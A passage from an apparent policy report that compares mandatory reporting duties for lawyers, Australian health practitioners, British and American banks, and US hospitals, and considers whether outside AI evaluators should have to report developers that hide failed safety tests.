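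The SRA limits the number of reports that a low threshold might cause. It does not expect solicitors to pass on every allegation and accepts that they may look into a concern first. It also says it is "highly unlikely" to take action against a solicitor who decides not to report after careful analysis, even if it disagrees with the decision.

### Objections to peer reporting

A lawyer could use the threat of a report to force an opponent to settle. In 1994 the ABA's ethics committee advised that lawyers may not bargain with a threat to report serious misconduct, because they have to report it whatever the opponent offers. California and Illinois also forbid lawyers to threaten disciplinary charges to gain an advantage in a civil dispute. These rules do little about a lawyer who reports an opponent out of spite without threatening first. California shields people who report misconduct from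 lawsuits, but *Proposed Rule 8.3* notes that the state also has criminal penalties for false and malicious reports. Regulators can also discard weak reports. In 2025 the ARDC's staff closed 2,666 cases after an initial review, more than half of those they closed that year.

Another objection is that lawyers will stop trusting colleagues who may have to inform on them. The title of the Daily Journal article compares California's rule with "Soviet Big Brother tactics". That comparison is overblown. Two veteran ethics lawyers told Karp that they had not seen a wave of accusations in their own practices. The worry is more serious for junior lawyers, who may have to report the person who pays them. David Carr, another ethics lawyer, had advised associates in that position. In England, a tribunal struck off Emily Scott over events during her traineeship, after she had delayed reporting breaches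 to the SRA, according to Solicitors Journal's *LSB signs off new SRA reporting rules*. The SRA's guidance now treats a junior position and fear of reprisals as mitigation. The American rule also exempts what lawyers learn in approved assistance programmes, so a lawyer can seek help for an addiction without obliging the colleagues who provide it to report them.

Enforcement is the weakest part of the system. Jonathan Arons, a San Francisco ethics lawyer, said that colleagues around the country could not think of a single prosecution for failure to report, and that there had been few if any. By June 2024 the State Bar had received no allegations that anyone had broken California's new duty. Supporters can reply that most people follow rules without being prosecuted, and that Illinois lawyers have filed hundreds of reports a year with very little enforcement. But Edward Lear, a former State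 Bar prosecutor, said most of the lawyers who called him about the rule wanted a clever reason not to report. Doctors also often stay silent about colleagues despite a duty to report them.

### Could AI evaluators have a similar duty?

Himmel was suspended from practising law for a year, and he could not have avoided the suspension by changing firms. AI evaluators do not generally need a licence, so most have no licence to suspend. A legislature could fine them instead, as American law does with auditors who fail to report to the SEC. But a small testing firm might close without paying the fine, and its staff could then start another.

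Licence fees also pay for enforcement, including investigators and boards with members of the public. Illinois had 96,997 registered lawyers in 2025, and the ARDC collected $20.6 million in registration and programme fees, about $212 per lawyer. If a state registered 200 AI evaluators and charged them the same, it would raise about $42,000, less than one investigator's salary. The state or the developers would have to cover most of the cost. In so small a field, it would also be hard to find expert judges who had never worked or competed with the accused.

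Lawyers report breaches of a code that courts have interpreted for decades, and most of them can recognise theft or forgery. California's lawyers still struggled with the new term "credible evidence". Evaluators have no settled code on which failed tests a developer must disclose, or on when a test is so badly designed that the developer may ignore it. A legislature could avoid much of this uncertainty by tying the duty to false statements about catastrophic risk, which California, New York and Illinois already prohibit. If it also adopted California's trigger for lawyers, an evaluator might have to report the failure of run 47 as soon as a developer's engineer who had worked on the test described it over lunch, if the evaluator knew that the published report claimed no failures.

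The ABA's confidentiality exception would defeat a duty for evaluators to report AI developers. Nearly everything an evaluator learns about a developer comes from working for it or inside it, so an exception for information about clients would cover almost every report worth making. The exception is workable for lawyers because they must report other lawyers, and Model Rule 8.3 never requires them to report a client who is not a lawyer. An evaluator's duty to report developers would have to override confidentiality, and only a statute could reliably do that.

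The lawyers' rule would adapt more easily to a duty for evaluators to report other evaluators. California's register of AI auditors, due by 2029, will let individuals report misconduct by registered auditors. Legislators could go further and require the auditors to report each other. A replacement auditor would be well placed to notice its predecessor's failings.

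## Doctors who must report other doctors

Doctors, like lawyers, often notice a colleague's failings before any regulator does, and in many places they have a duty to report the serious ones. Researchers have asked doctors what they did when they knew a colleague was dangerous, so more is known about silence among doctors than among lawyers. Australia has one of the broadest reporting duties, and the most useful survey comes from the United States.

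### Australia's mandatory notifications

Since 2010, every Australian state and territory has required health practitioners to report certain conduct by other practitioners. The duty now covers 16 professions, including doctors, nurses, psychologists and paramedics. The law's common text is a schedule to Queensland's *Health Practitioner Regulation National Law Act 2009*, and the states apply it with local changes. In most of the country, reports go to the Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (Ahpra).

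The duty begins when a practitioner, in the course of their work, forms a reasonable belief that another practitioner has engaged in "notifiable conduct". There are four kinds:

- practising while intoxicated by alcohol or drugs
- sexual misconduct in connection with their practice
- placing the public at risk of substantial harm because of an impairment, such as an addiction or a failing memory
- placing the public at risk of harm through a significant departure from accepted professional standards

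The practitioner must then notify the regulator as soon as practicable. Employers have the same duty. Universities must report students whose impairment may put patients at substantial risk during clinical training. Patients and everyone else may report on wider grounds, for example that a practitioner's care "may be" below the standard reasonably expected.

In Australia, a practitioner need not report conduct if they know, or reasonably believe, that the regulator has already heard about it. The Illinois Supreme Court applied a stricter rule to James Himmel, who had to report another lawyer's theft whether or not his client had complained. The Australian duty also excludes what practitioners learn while advising on a legal case or handling a claim for a colleague's insurer.

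Staying silent is not a crime, but it can lead to professional discipline, as it can for lawyers. *A reminder of what is notifiable conduct* (Dell'Oro, 2015) describes a doctor who owned a clinic and did not report that another doctor there was having a sexual relationship with a patient. A tribunal in Canberra found that the owner had breached the duty to report. Such cases seem to be rare. Ahpra tells practitioners in its *Resources* that action is "not common" and that fear of a penalty should not be their reason for reporting.

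Anyone who reports in good faith is immune from civil, criminal and administrative liability, including for defamation. The same applies to people who supplied the information in good faith, such as a nurse who told a hospital's medical director what she had seen.

Protection against retaliation came much later. According to Ahpra's *Greater protection for people who raise concerns about health practitioners* (2025), retaliating against someone for raising a concern with a regulator became an offence on 1 December 2025. The maximum fine is A$60,000 for an individual and A$120,000 for a company. A non-disclosure agreement is now void to the extent that it prevents a good-faith report, and an employer that asks for one about a practitioner's conduct must state in writing that the agreement does not limit such reports. Queensland left both provisions out of its version of the law. Auditors under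 Illinois's AI act have no such exception for good-faith reports.

### Who reported whom

In *Mandatory reports of concerns about the health, performance and conduct* (2014), Bismark, Spittal and colleagues reviewed the forms for 819 mandatory notifications that Ahpra received between November 2011 and December 2012. They had no data from New South Wales, which handles its own cases. Most of the notifications concerned poor standards, usually of clinical care.

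| Ground | Share | One of the allegations |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from professional standards | 62% | An optometrist did not refer a child with a squint for two years, and the child's sight suffered permanently |
| Impairment | 17% | A midwife had trouble with calculations after a head injury |
| Intoxication | 13% | A surgeon smelled of alcohol and reacted slowly while operating |
| Sexual misconduct | 8% | A psychologist asked a patient to move in with her |

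Where the researchers could identify the relationship, fellow practitioners made 46% of the notifications, employers made 46%, and practitioners treating the person they reported made 8%. In 80% of cases the person reporting and the person reported belonged to the same profession, although critics of the law had feared that doctors, nurses and others would use it against one another in disputes between professions.

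Bismark and colleagues were more concerned about the reports that people weren't making. Nurses made about half of all notifications and often see doctors at work, yet nurses reporting doctors made up only 3% of cases. They suspected that the law had not removed whatever makes it hard for nurses to report doctors.

Only about a quarter of the people who reported had seen the conduct themselves. In just over half the cases, they had heard about it from a patient, a colleague or someone else. Under a rule that requires actual knowledge, like the American Bar Association's rule for lawyers, many could have said they did not know. A rule that requires only reasonable belief allows for second-hand information if it is convincing enough.

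Rates of reporting under the duty also varied widely across Australia. After adjusting for differences such as age and profession, the researchers found about 62 notifications a year for every 10,000 practitioners in South Australia and 13 in the Northern Territory. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in conduct, but they thought awareness of the duty and willingness to report probably varied too. They could not tell whether the duty had increased reporting overall, because Australia had reformed the rest of its system for regulating practitioners at the same time.

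### What the regulator did with health reports

In 2014 it was too early to say what had come of the notifications, because the regulator had finished with so few of them. *Health Impairment Notifications About Doctors to the Australian Medical Regulator, 2012–2022* (Bismark, Hettiarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives outcomes for one type, reports that a doctor's health might be endangering patients. It analysed 1,732 of these reports, 536 of them mandatory, and again excluded New South Wales.

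The regulator had reached a final decision on 1,708 of the reports by June 2024. It took no further action on 61%. In 12% the doctor voluntarily agreed to conditions. In 21.5% the regulator or a tribunal restricted the doctor's practice or, in 13 cases, removed the doctor from practice. Most of the remaining cases ended with a caution or similar step.

A report that led to no action may still have been accurate, because the doctor may have recovered or been managing the illness well. The figures also combine mandatory and voluntary reports, so they do not show how often a practitioner with a duty to report was right. The paper declares that one of its authors was chief executive of Ahpra throughout the period.

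The reports concerned 1.1% of the doctors registered during the decade. The researchers cite an American estimate that about 3% of doctors each year have a health condition that impairs them. The estimate is rough and comes from another country, but the gap is wide enough to support their view that the regulator probably does not hear about every impaired doctor.

### Doctors who treat their colleagues

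The law requires less of a practitioner who learns about a problem while treating the colleague. In cases of impairment, intoxication or poor standards, the treating practitioner must report only if they reasonably believe the colleague is placing the public at "substantial risk of harm". This test differs from the ordinary rule on impairment, which refers to a "risk of substantial harm". A small chance of a catastrophic mistake could meet the ordinary rule, but a treating practitioner has to report only if they believe harm is considerably more likely than that. In deciding, they may take into account whether treatment is keeping the impairment under control.

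Suppose a surgeon tells her psychiatrist that she has operated after drinking. She is now on leave and following her treatment. The psychiatrist does not have to report her, because she is not putting patients at risk. If she goes back to operating and keeps drinking, the psychiatrist probably has to report her. A nurse who worked beside her and reasonably believed that she was drunk in the operating theatre had to report her and did not need to assess the risk first.

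Sexual misconduct is an exception. Treating practitioners have a wider duty than other practitioners here, because they must report even a colleague they reasonably believe is only "at risk of engaging" in it.

The higher threshold responds to a worry that sick doctors will avoid treatment if their own doctor may have to report them. *What is mandatory reporting?*, a guide from the Australian medical insurer MIPS, sets out the argument that a duty to report undermines unwell practitioners' trust in the people treating them. If the duty leads a doctor to avoid treatment, it may make that doctor more dangerous to patients. Western Australia exempts treating practitioners completely. AMSA, the national association of medical students, wants the other states to do the same (*Medical Student Registration and Mandatory Reporting 2022*, 2023).

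There is some evidence that doctors have this fear. Bismark and colleagues, citing earlier interviews with doctors in Australia and New Zealand, list fear of regulatory consequences among the barriers to doctors getting care. But the risk of a report seems small. In the ten years they studied, treating practitioners made 105 mandatory reports about doctors' health, fewer than 20 in any year, among more than 100,000 registered doctors. The number did not fall much after legislators raised the threshold in 2019.

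Treating practitioners may have been reporting only the worst cases all along, in which case doctors have little to fear from seeing one. Or the doctors with the most to hide may have avoided treatment, so no treating practitioner could report them. The number of reports is consistent with either explanation. Comparing how often doctors seek treatment in Western Australia and elsewhere might show which is right, but neither of the two studies of notifications did this. Doctors are evidently afraid of the duty, but nobody seems to have measured how many go without treatment because of it.

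### American doctors who knew and stayed silent

Notifications give no information about the people who knew and did not report. To learn about them, DesRoches, Rao and colleagues mailed a questionnaire in 2009 to a random sample of American doctors in seven specialties, and published the results in *Physicians’ Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences* (2010). Of the 2,938 eligible doctors, 1,891 (64.4%) replied.

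On the questionnaire, 64% of doctors completely agreed that doctors should report all significantly impaired or incompetent colleagues to a relevant authority. Seventeen per cent (309 doctors) said they had had direct personal knowledge of such a colleague in their own hospital, group or practice in the past three years. Of these, 67% had reported the most recent case. The rest had not, even though the American Medical Association's code of ethics and the laws of many states require it.

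The true rate of reporting was probably lower than 67%, because people do not like to admit that they failed in a duty. The survey also counted reports to the doctor's own hospital or clinic, so regulators may have heard about fewer of the cases. But some of the colleagues may have been competent, because a doctor might describe a disagreement over treatment as incompetence, and the researchers could not check.

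Edward Langston, a board member of the American Medical Association, was more optimistic. He told American Medical News (2010) that only 5% of the doctors surveyed had failed to report a colleague when they should have, and that the vast majority were doing the right thing. The 5% figure is roughly correct, but most of the doctors surveyed had nobody to report. The figure that matters to patients is how often doctors who know about a dangerous colleague report it.

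All 309 doctors also answered questions about why they had kept quiet, if at any time in those three years they had. These were the most common reasons:

| Reason for not reporting | Share of the 309 |
|---|---|
| Someone else was taking care of the problem | 19% |
| Nothing would happen as a result | 15% |
| Fear of retribution | 12% |
| It was not their responsibility | 10% |
| The colleague would receive too harsh a punishment | 9% |

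A doctor sometimes has a good reason not to report a colleague, because the hospital may already be dealing with the problem. But if four doctors know about the same surgeon and each assumes that another has reported him, nobody reports him. Australian law excuses a practitioner on this ground only if they reasonably believe that someone has told the regulator, so a rumour that management is "handling it" would not be enough.

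Changing the duty is less likely to overcome the belief that nothing would happen, since that belief is about the regulator. The belief may also be accurate, as it was for years with complaints about the lawyer Thomas Girardi in California. DesRoches and colleagues suggest telling doctors in confidence what came of their reports, and keeping their names confidential to reduce fear of retribution.

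Among doctors who knew of an impaired or incompetent colleague, about three-quarters of those in hospitals and medical schools reported the latest case, compared with 44% of those in practices with only one or two doctors. The researchers suggest that doctors on their own may not know how to report, or may depend on other doctors for referrals and fear losing that work or their reputation. Doctors who had trained abroad also reported less often than those who had trained in the United States (45% against 73%), perhaps because they felt more vulnerable.

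Later surveys do not settle whether the pattern still holds. Medscape, a medical news site, reported in *Would you report an impaired physician* that most doctors it surveyed said they would report an impaired colleague. DesRoches thought the figure was probably too high, because people tend to idealise their answers to hypothetical questions. Her own survey had asked doctors about colleagues they actually knew.

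Neither the American survey nor the Australian studies show how much difference a legal duty makes. DesRoches and colleagues did not compare states with and without a reporting law, so such laws may have raised the rate to 67% from something much lower. Bismark, Morris and Clarke argue in *Mandatory reporting of impaired medical practitioners* (2014) that a legal duty can also reinforce the priority of patient safety and start a discussion within the profession. They may well be right, but in 2009 about a third of the American doctors who knew of a dangerous colleague still did not report the most recent one they knew of.

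### AI specialists who know one another

Few people test frontier AI models, and they move between the same few organizations. They may need a rival's recommendation for their next job or contract, much as a doctor in a small practice needs referrals. If a law required them to report one another's misconduct and did nothing else, a substantial minority of those with direct knowledge of misconduct would probably stay silent, even if most of the field supported the duty.

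The survey does not justify predicting that the minority would be a third. It is from 2009, and its low figure for small practices rests on only 63 doctors. Nobody has tested whether those doctors stayed silent because they depended on referrals. Doctors were also deciding whether to report an individual, who might be a sick friend with a career to lose. An evaluator who finds that a developer has hidden a failed test would be reporting a company, which may attract less sympathy but can retaliate more effectively.

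The evidence on medicine is also little help in predicting the effect of a serious penalty for silence. Australian regulators rarely take action against those who fail to report, so practitioners' behavior there cannot show how AI specialists would act if they expected to lose their accreditation for staying silent.

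## Banks that must report on suspicion

British and American banks must report on less evidence than Australian doctors or most American lawyers. The doctors have to report a colleague on a reasonable belief, and the lawyers have to report one another only when they know of misconduct. A bank has to tell the authorities if it merely suspects a customer of handling criminal money, and it may not tell the customer that it has done so. Banks and other businesses in the two countries file millions of these reports a year, so the drawbacks of requiring reports on mere suspicion are easier to see here than in any other industry.

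### The British and American rules

Money laundering means hiding or moving the proceeds of crime. In Britain the duty to report it comes from section 330 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, which is in *Part 7 Money Laundering*. A person commits an offence if four conditions hold:

1. They know or suspect that someone else is engaged in money laundering, or have reasonable grounds for knowing or suspecting it.
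2. The information came to them in the course of business in the "regulated sector", which includes banks, accountants and many lawyers.
3. They can identify the launderer or locate the property, or the information may help somebody else to do so.
4. They do not report as soon as practicable, either to the National Crime Agency (NCA) or to their employer's nominated officer, the colleague who decides which reports to pass on.

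The duty falls on individuals, so a bank clerk can go to prison for staying silent. A clerk who suspects a customer must report even if the suspicion has no reasonable basis. A clerk who suspected nothing can still be guilty if a reasonable person would have been suspicious. The Act softens this second rule for employees whose employer failed to give them the required training. It also exempts anyone with a reasonable excuse for not reporting, and lawyers who learned the facts in privileged circumstances, unless the client shared those facts to further a crime.

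American banks file suspicious activity reports with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial intelligence bureau. Under the eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a bank must report a transaction of at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime or that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules. It must also report a transaction of that size that has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for the customer, if it has examined the facts and knows of no reasonable explanation. The minimum amount varies with the case, and banks must report crimes by their own insiders whatever the sum, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for bank examiners.

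The bank must report within 30 days of detecting the suspicious facts, or within 60 if it has not identified a suspect. If the laundering is ongoing, it must also telephone the police or another suitable agency immediately. Firms that arrange trades on financial markets have a similar duty to report suspicious trading.

### The coffee-bar case

The British definition of suspicion comes from the Court of Appeal's *Regina v Hilda Gondwe Da Silva* (2006). Mario Da Silva managed the coffee bars at King's Cross station in London and claimed wages for people who were not working there. The money went into two bank accounts that his wife, Hilda, operated. A jury convicted her of helping him keep the proceeds while "knowing or suspecting" that he was a criminal. The trial judge had told the jurors that any "inkling or fleeting thought" about where the money came from would be enough.

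The Court of Appeal thought those words could mislead. It held that to suspect something, a person must think there is a "more than fanciful" possibility that it is true. Unease alone is not enough, but the suspicion need not be clear, firmly grounded or reasonable. The judges added that a jury might need a special direction about someone who had a suspicion, thought again and honestly dismissed it. They upheld Hilda Da Silva's convictions because the evidence against her was strong.

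The case concerned an older statute on helping criminals, not a failure to report. But the judges noted that the 2002 Act also uses "suspects" in some places and "reasonable grounds" in others, and businesses now rely on the definition when deciding whether to report.

In the run 47 example, an evaluator might first suspect a hidden failure, then find that the developer's software often skipped numbers and honestly dismiss the idea. Under *Da Silva*, it would probably no longer have a suspicion.

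### Secrecy, immunity and punishment

A customer who learns of a report can move the money or destroy records, so American banks and their staff may not disclose a report or anything that would reveal its existence. If a court subpoenas one, the bank must refuse to produce it and inform FinCEN. In Britain, a person in the regulated sector who reveals a report in a way likely to damage an investigation commits the offence of tipping off, which carries a maximum sentence of two years.

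Secrecy can be very hard on innocent customers, particularly in Britain, where a bank that suspects it is holding criminal property can ask the National Crime Agency (NCA) for consent before moving it. The NCA has seven working days to answer. If it refuses, the bank must wait another 31 days, and a court can extend that by several months. The Law Commission's *Anti-money laundering* (2019), a review by the official body that recommends law reforms in England and Wales, describes a barrister whose personal and business accounts were frozen at Christmas. His bank could not tell him why, and he had £20 in cash. He got an urgent injunction and recovered his money, but the bank then closed his accounts.

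Banks get strong protection in return. The American rule shields a bank and its staff from liability to anyone for making a report, even a voluntary one, and for not telling the customer about it. Under British law, a report does not breach any restriction on disclosure, including a bank's duty of confidence to its customers. An evaluator with the same protection would not have to work out whether a court would enforce its confidentiality agreement with a developer.

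The maximum sentence under section 330 is five years. Kingsley Napley (2021) noted that prosecutions had been rare, but that new guidance let prosecutors charge someone with failing to report even without enough evidence that laundering had taken place. American authorities mostly penalise the bank. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to federal charges and agreed to pay about $3 billion over failures that had left many suspicious transactions unreported.

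### 866,616 reports in a year

British businesses submitted 866,616 reports between April 2024 and March 2025, or about 2,400 a day, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026), a summary of the official figures. The National Crime Agency's *Suspicious Activity Reports* shows that banks sent 725,382 of them through its new online portal alone. The total has fallen slightly from roughly 901,000 in 2021–22, which The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds* gives as the record. In the United States, FinCEN counted about 4.6 million reports in its 2023 financial year.

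By contrast, American company auditors sent the Securities and Exchange Commission 29 reports in more than seven years. Auditors report only after the directors have had a chance to act, and there are also far fewer listed companies than bank customers.

The reports have some value. The UK government's *Economic crime plan 2 outcomes progress report* estimates that they helped the authorities deny suspects £230.4 million in the financial year ending 2023, 36% of all the assets denied that year. Of the reports made in 2024–25, 57,666 were requests for consent, and these led to a record £382.6 million in denied assets, according to IPA's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026). Other reports may stay unused in the database for years, but a director at the NCA told Parliament that one could become relevant when an investigation began two, three or even five years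 later.

### What the Law Commission found in the reports

Until 2019 nobody outside the system had checked the quality of British reports. The Law Commission's researchers read the consent requests from five separate weekdays and a random sample of 100 ordinary reports. The daily counts of consent requests add up to 563, although the review elsewhere gives the sample size as 536.

About 15% of the consent requests and 13% of the ordinary reports did not show a suspicion that met the *Da Silva* test. In one request, a bank asked for consent to a payment of less than £100 to an ordinary shop in Amsterdam, because the customer might conceivably buy something that a drug user could use. The customer's account was frozen until the NCA replied. Another reporter asked for consent because they had never handled a transfer from a particular country, although the customer, who was buying a house,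 had documented where the money came from.

The researchers could judge only what people had written down, and some clerks may have had good reasons for suspicion but described them badly. They also had no police officers to tell them which reports were useful. But if the samples were typical, most reports come from people applying the law correctly, so removing every report that fell short of suspicion would still leave Britain with roughly 750,000 a year.

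Staff told the Law Commission that fear of prosecution often overrode their judgment about whether to report. The law firm Dickson Minto said that almost none of the reports it had to make seemed useful to the NCA. But Tristram Hicks, a former senior detective, called the reports a unique way to detect unreported crimes. He and two colleagues thought the NCA should explain the reports' value better instead of stopping them.

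The Law Commission considered requiring a report only when someone had reasonable grounds for suspicion as well as actual suspicion. This would have narrowed the duty by excusing people whose suspicion had no objective basis, whereas section 330 uses reasonable grounds to widen it to people who should have suspected something. The change could have eliminated many reports, including some that might have mattered later, since only about half of the consent requests and 32% of the ordinary reports gave even one objective reason.

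In the end the Law Commission recommended official guidance on suspicion and more research, followed by an advisory board's review of the threshold. The UK government's *Response to Law Commission review of the SARs regime* (2024) rejected both ideas, noting that people consulted about a higher threshold had disagreed. Fisher, in *Law Commission misses generational opportunity to improve the law on suspicion*, blamed the unclear threshold for defensive reporting and thought the Commission should have recommended a firmer statutory change.

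Governments have made smaller changes instead. Britain lets banks process payments below a set sum without asking for consent. It raised that sum from £250 to £1,000 in 2023, and to £3,000 in July 2025. In October 2025 American regulators told banks that they did not have to document every decision not to file a report. Neither of the 2025 measures changed what triggers a report.

### How reports lose their meaning

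The economist Előd Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modeled how a duty to report can defeat itself by producing so many false alarms that real ones are ignored. In his model, a bank is fined if it fails to report a transaction that later proves to be laundering, but not if it reports an innocent one.

The bank in the model can never be sure about a transaction. It can pay to monitor the transaction, which gives an imperfect signal of whether it is suspicious, and then decides whether to report it. The government sees only whether the bank reported, because a short form cannot convey everything the bank knows. It uses that information to decide how hard to investigate. The bank reports whenever the fine it expects for not reporting exceeds the cost of filing.

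If the fine is very low, the bank does not monitor. With a moderate fine, it monitors and reports only suspicious transactions, which is the best result for society. With a very high fine, it reports everything, and investigators learn no more than if it had reported nothing. Society is then worse off than with no fine at all, because it has also paid for the monitoring and paperwork.

Takáts concludes that the fine for not reporting should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate harder, which already makes silence riskier for the bank. He also suggests charging banks a fee for each report, which would make them consider the work that each extra report creates for the people who read it. The fees could be returned to the industry as a whole.

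Takáts's American evidence fits his model. Fines rose about sixfold between 1996 and 2001 and reports grew rapidly, yet prosecutions for laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. But this pattern has other possible explanations, such as a shift in investigators' priorities after the attacks of September 2001, and Takáts calls the evidence scattered.

Later research in Italy gives some reason to think that pressure on banks need not ruin their reports. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks before and after official inspections. Banks filed more reports after being inspected, and the additional reports were not all poor. Inspections may be a better way than fines to enforce a low threshold for reporting, because an inspector can see whether a bank's procedures are sensible, while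 a fine for a missed case punishes only the outcome.

### Suspicion or knowledge: an invented example

Suppose that in a year outsiders make 1,000 observations at AI developers, such as noticing a gap in a log or hearing an odd remark from an engineer, and that 20 of these observations involve real concealment. Under a duty triggered by suspicion, outsiders would report 18 of the 20, but also 98 innocent observations. Under a duty triggered by actual knowledge, they would report 6 of the 20 and 1 innocent observation.

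| | Suspicion | Actual knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 116 | 7 |
| Real concealment found | 18 | 6 |
| False alarms | 98 | 1 |
| Share of reports that are sound | 16% | 86% |
| Concealment missed | 2 | 14 |

If the duty to report requires knowledge rather than suspicion, the regulator gets much more reliable reports, but most of the concealment goes unreported. To choose between the two triggers, a legislature has to compare the harm from a missed case with the effort of checking a report.

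Suppose each report costs $10,000 to check. The suspicion trigger produces 109 more reports and finds 12 more cases, so the extra checking costs $1.09 million, or about $91,000 for each extra case. If each false alarm also costs the developer $20,000 in lawyers and staff time, the figure rises to about $250,000. That would be too much to spend to discover that a developer had exaggerated how well its model writes poetry, but cheap if the developer had hidden that its model could help someone attack a hospital's computers.

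The calculation assumes that the regulator can check every report. If it has staff to check only 20 of the 116, chosen at random, it will find about 3 real cases. Under the knowledge trigger it would receive only 7 reports, check them all and find 6 real cases. It would need to check at least 39 of the 116 to expect to find more under the suspicion trigger. A legislature that chooses suspicion but doesn't pay for enough staff may therefore uncover less concealment than one that chooses knowledge.

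Reporters can reduce this problem by stating how sure they are and why. If the 7 reports based on knowledge are marked as such among the 116, the regulator can check those first and find the same 6 cases. It can then use its remaining capacity to check 13 of the weaker reports, and should find one or two more cases. Investigators would then see more than whether someone reported, which is all they see in Takáts's model. This works only if people describe their evidence honestly, and a frightened or ambitious reporter might exaggerate.

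Takáts's warning about fines also applies. Under the suspicion trigger, evaluators leave 884 observations unreported, 2 of which involve real concealment. Suppose a report costs an evaluator $500 to write, and unreported concealment has a 10% chance of coming to light. If the regulator fines evaluators $1 million for each missed case that is discovered, the expected fine for ignoring an apparently innocent observation is about $226, which is less than the cost of reporting it. With a fine of $5 million, the expected fine is about $1,130, so it is cheaper to report everything. The regulator would then receive 1,000 reports, only 2% of which would involve real concealment. Adding a $1,000 filing fee would make it cheaper to leave innocent observations unreported again, without discouraging reports of suspicious ones.

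### What differs for AI

A regulator of frontier AI would probably receive far fewer than 866,616 reports a year. A handful of companies train frontier models and few organizations test them closely, so even a duty triggered by suspicion would probably produce only dozens or hundreds. The number is unlikely to approach banking's unless the duty also covers ordinary customers, who see many wrong answers and usually cannot tell whether the developer concealed anything.

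But each report would take much longer to read. Police can search a bank's report for a name, an address or a telephone number. An official assessing a hidden test failure may have to read thousands of lines of transcript and judge whether the test was valid. The three specialists who studied the Hugging Face break-in relied on AI agents to read most of their material. A regulator with five qualified people could fall behind with a few dozen such reports.

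Banks also have familiar patterns to look for. A customer who makes several cash deposits just below $10,000 is probably trying to avoid a separate American rule, which requires banks to report all cash transactions above that amount, suspicious or not. Evaluators have no such list of signs of concealment. A regulator could start one with a few events that evaluators must report without having to judge the motive, such as a developer's refusal to hand over the log of a test it has cited in public. A dishonest company could learn to stay just outside these rules, as some bank customers do by keeping deposits below the threshold.

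Evaluators may be easier to judge fairly than banks. In Takáts's model, nobody can later reconstruct what the bank knew, so the authorities can punish it only on the basis of the outcome. An evaluator that keeps its logs and notes can show what it saw. The regulator could penalise it for ignoring clear evidence and excuse it for missing something that looked suspicious only afterwards.

Secrecy would be harder to achieve than in banking. A customer with accounts at several banks often cannot tell which one filed a report, but a developer with one outside evaluator would guess immediately. Evaluators would therefore need protection against retaliation even if reports were confidential. A ban on tipping off the developer would also be hard to reconcile with proposals for evaluators to take their concerns to its senior staff and board first. Those proposals would give a developer that wanted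 to destroy evidence plenty of warning before a report was filed.

A compromise could follow the American rule, which generally keeps the report confidential but not the underlying facts. An evaluator could ask the developer about the missing run 47 without revealing that it had written to a regulator. The developer could then give an innocent explanation before anyone investigated, although the question would also alert a guilty developer.

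American banks can also share the facts behind a suspicion with one another to file a joint report, provided they do not alert the customer. A similar exception for AI would let an evaluator and a cloud company compare their records despite their confidentiality agreements, and send the regulator a joint report with stronger evidence than either could provide alone.

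## Hospitals, sellers and suppliers that must report dangerous products

Several American product-safety laws require outsiders to report only that a product may be dangerous, whereas a bank's report casts suspicion on a customer. A hospital must report a medical device that may have killed a patient, even if it has no complaint about the manufacturer. Similar duties apply to shops, chemical distributors and firms that supply parts to nuclear plants.

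### When a hospital must report a device

In 1986 GAO found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Congress passed a law in 1990 requiring hospitals to report such problems. According to the Federal Register, hospitals' duty took effect on 28 November 1991, and distributors' duty followed six months later.

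The current rules, *Medical Device Reporting* (21 CFR Part 803, 2021), cover hospitals, nursing homes, surgical centres and outpatient clinics, but not doctors' offices. A hospital must report when it learns of information that "reasonably suggests" that a device caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or may have. An injury is serious if it threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage.

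A hospital counts as aware once its medical personnel have the information. Medical personnel include doctors, nurses, the staff who receive complaints, and their supervisors. If a nurse sees an infusion pump give a patient ten times the right dose and the patient dies, the hospital's deadline starts even if its managers have heard nothing.

Any information can trigger the duty to report, including a professional opinion. Mistakes by users count too, so the hospital would have to report the death even if the nurse had set the pump wrongly. It does not have to report if it has information that would lead a qualified person, such as a doctor or a biomedical engineer, to reasonably conclude that the device was not a cause. But it must keep that information on file for inspectors to check.

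The hospital has ten working days to report. If the nurse learned of the death on Monday 2 March 2026, the report was due by Monday 16 March. The hospital reports deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but reports serious injuries only to the manufacturer, unless it does not know who that is. It also sends the FDA a summary each January. It does not have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody.

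A hospital must report what it reasonably knows, including what it can learn by following up internally. It does not have to investigate further, according to FindLaw's *If I am a user facility, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, which reproduces the rule. A report is not necessarily an admission that the device or the hospital's staff caused the harm. The FDA generally may not reveal which hospital made a report, but it may tell the manufacturer.

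The rules require less of most sellers. eCFR's *If I am an importer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires importers to report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA and the manufacturer within 30 days. Other distributors only have to keep records of complaints, because Congress ended their duty to report in 1997.

### The power morcellator

A power morcellator has a spinning blade that cuts tissue into pieces small enough to remove through a tiny incision. Surgeons used it to treat fibroids, which are benign growths in the uterus. Some growths that look like fibroids are uterine sarcomas, an aggressive cancer that is hard to recognise before surgery, and the device can spread the cancer through the abdomen.

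GAO's *Cancer Risk Led FDA to Warn Against Certain Uses of Power Morcellators* (2017) describes how long the FDA took to act on this danger. When the FDA cleared the first morcellator for sale in June 1991, its officials already knew that such devices could spread tissue. The FDA eventually cleared 25 of the devices, and the labels of 12 recommended using a bag when cutting up cancerous tissue, but a surgeon who did not suspect cancer had no reason to follow that advice.

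GAO found 30 articles from 1980 to 2012 that mentioned the risk of spreading tissue or the need to remove every fragment. Most were small studies or reports of single cases. One from 2012 covered 1,091 operations at a single hospital and found unsuspected sarcomas at nine times the 1-in-10,000 rate doctors were quoting to patients.

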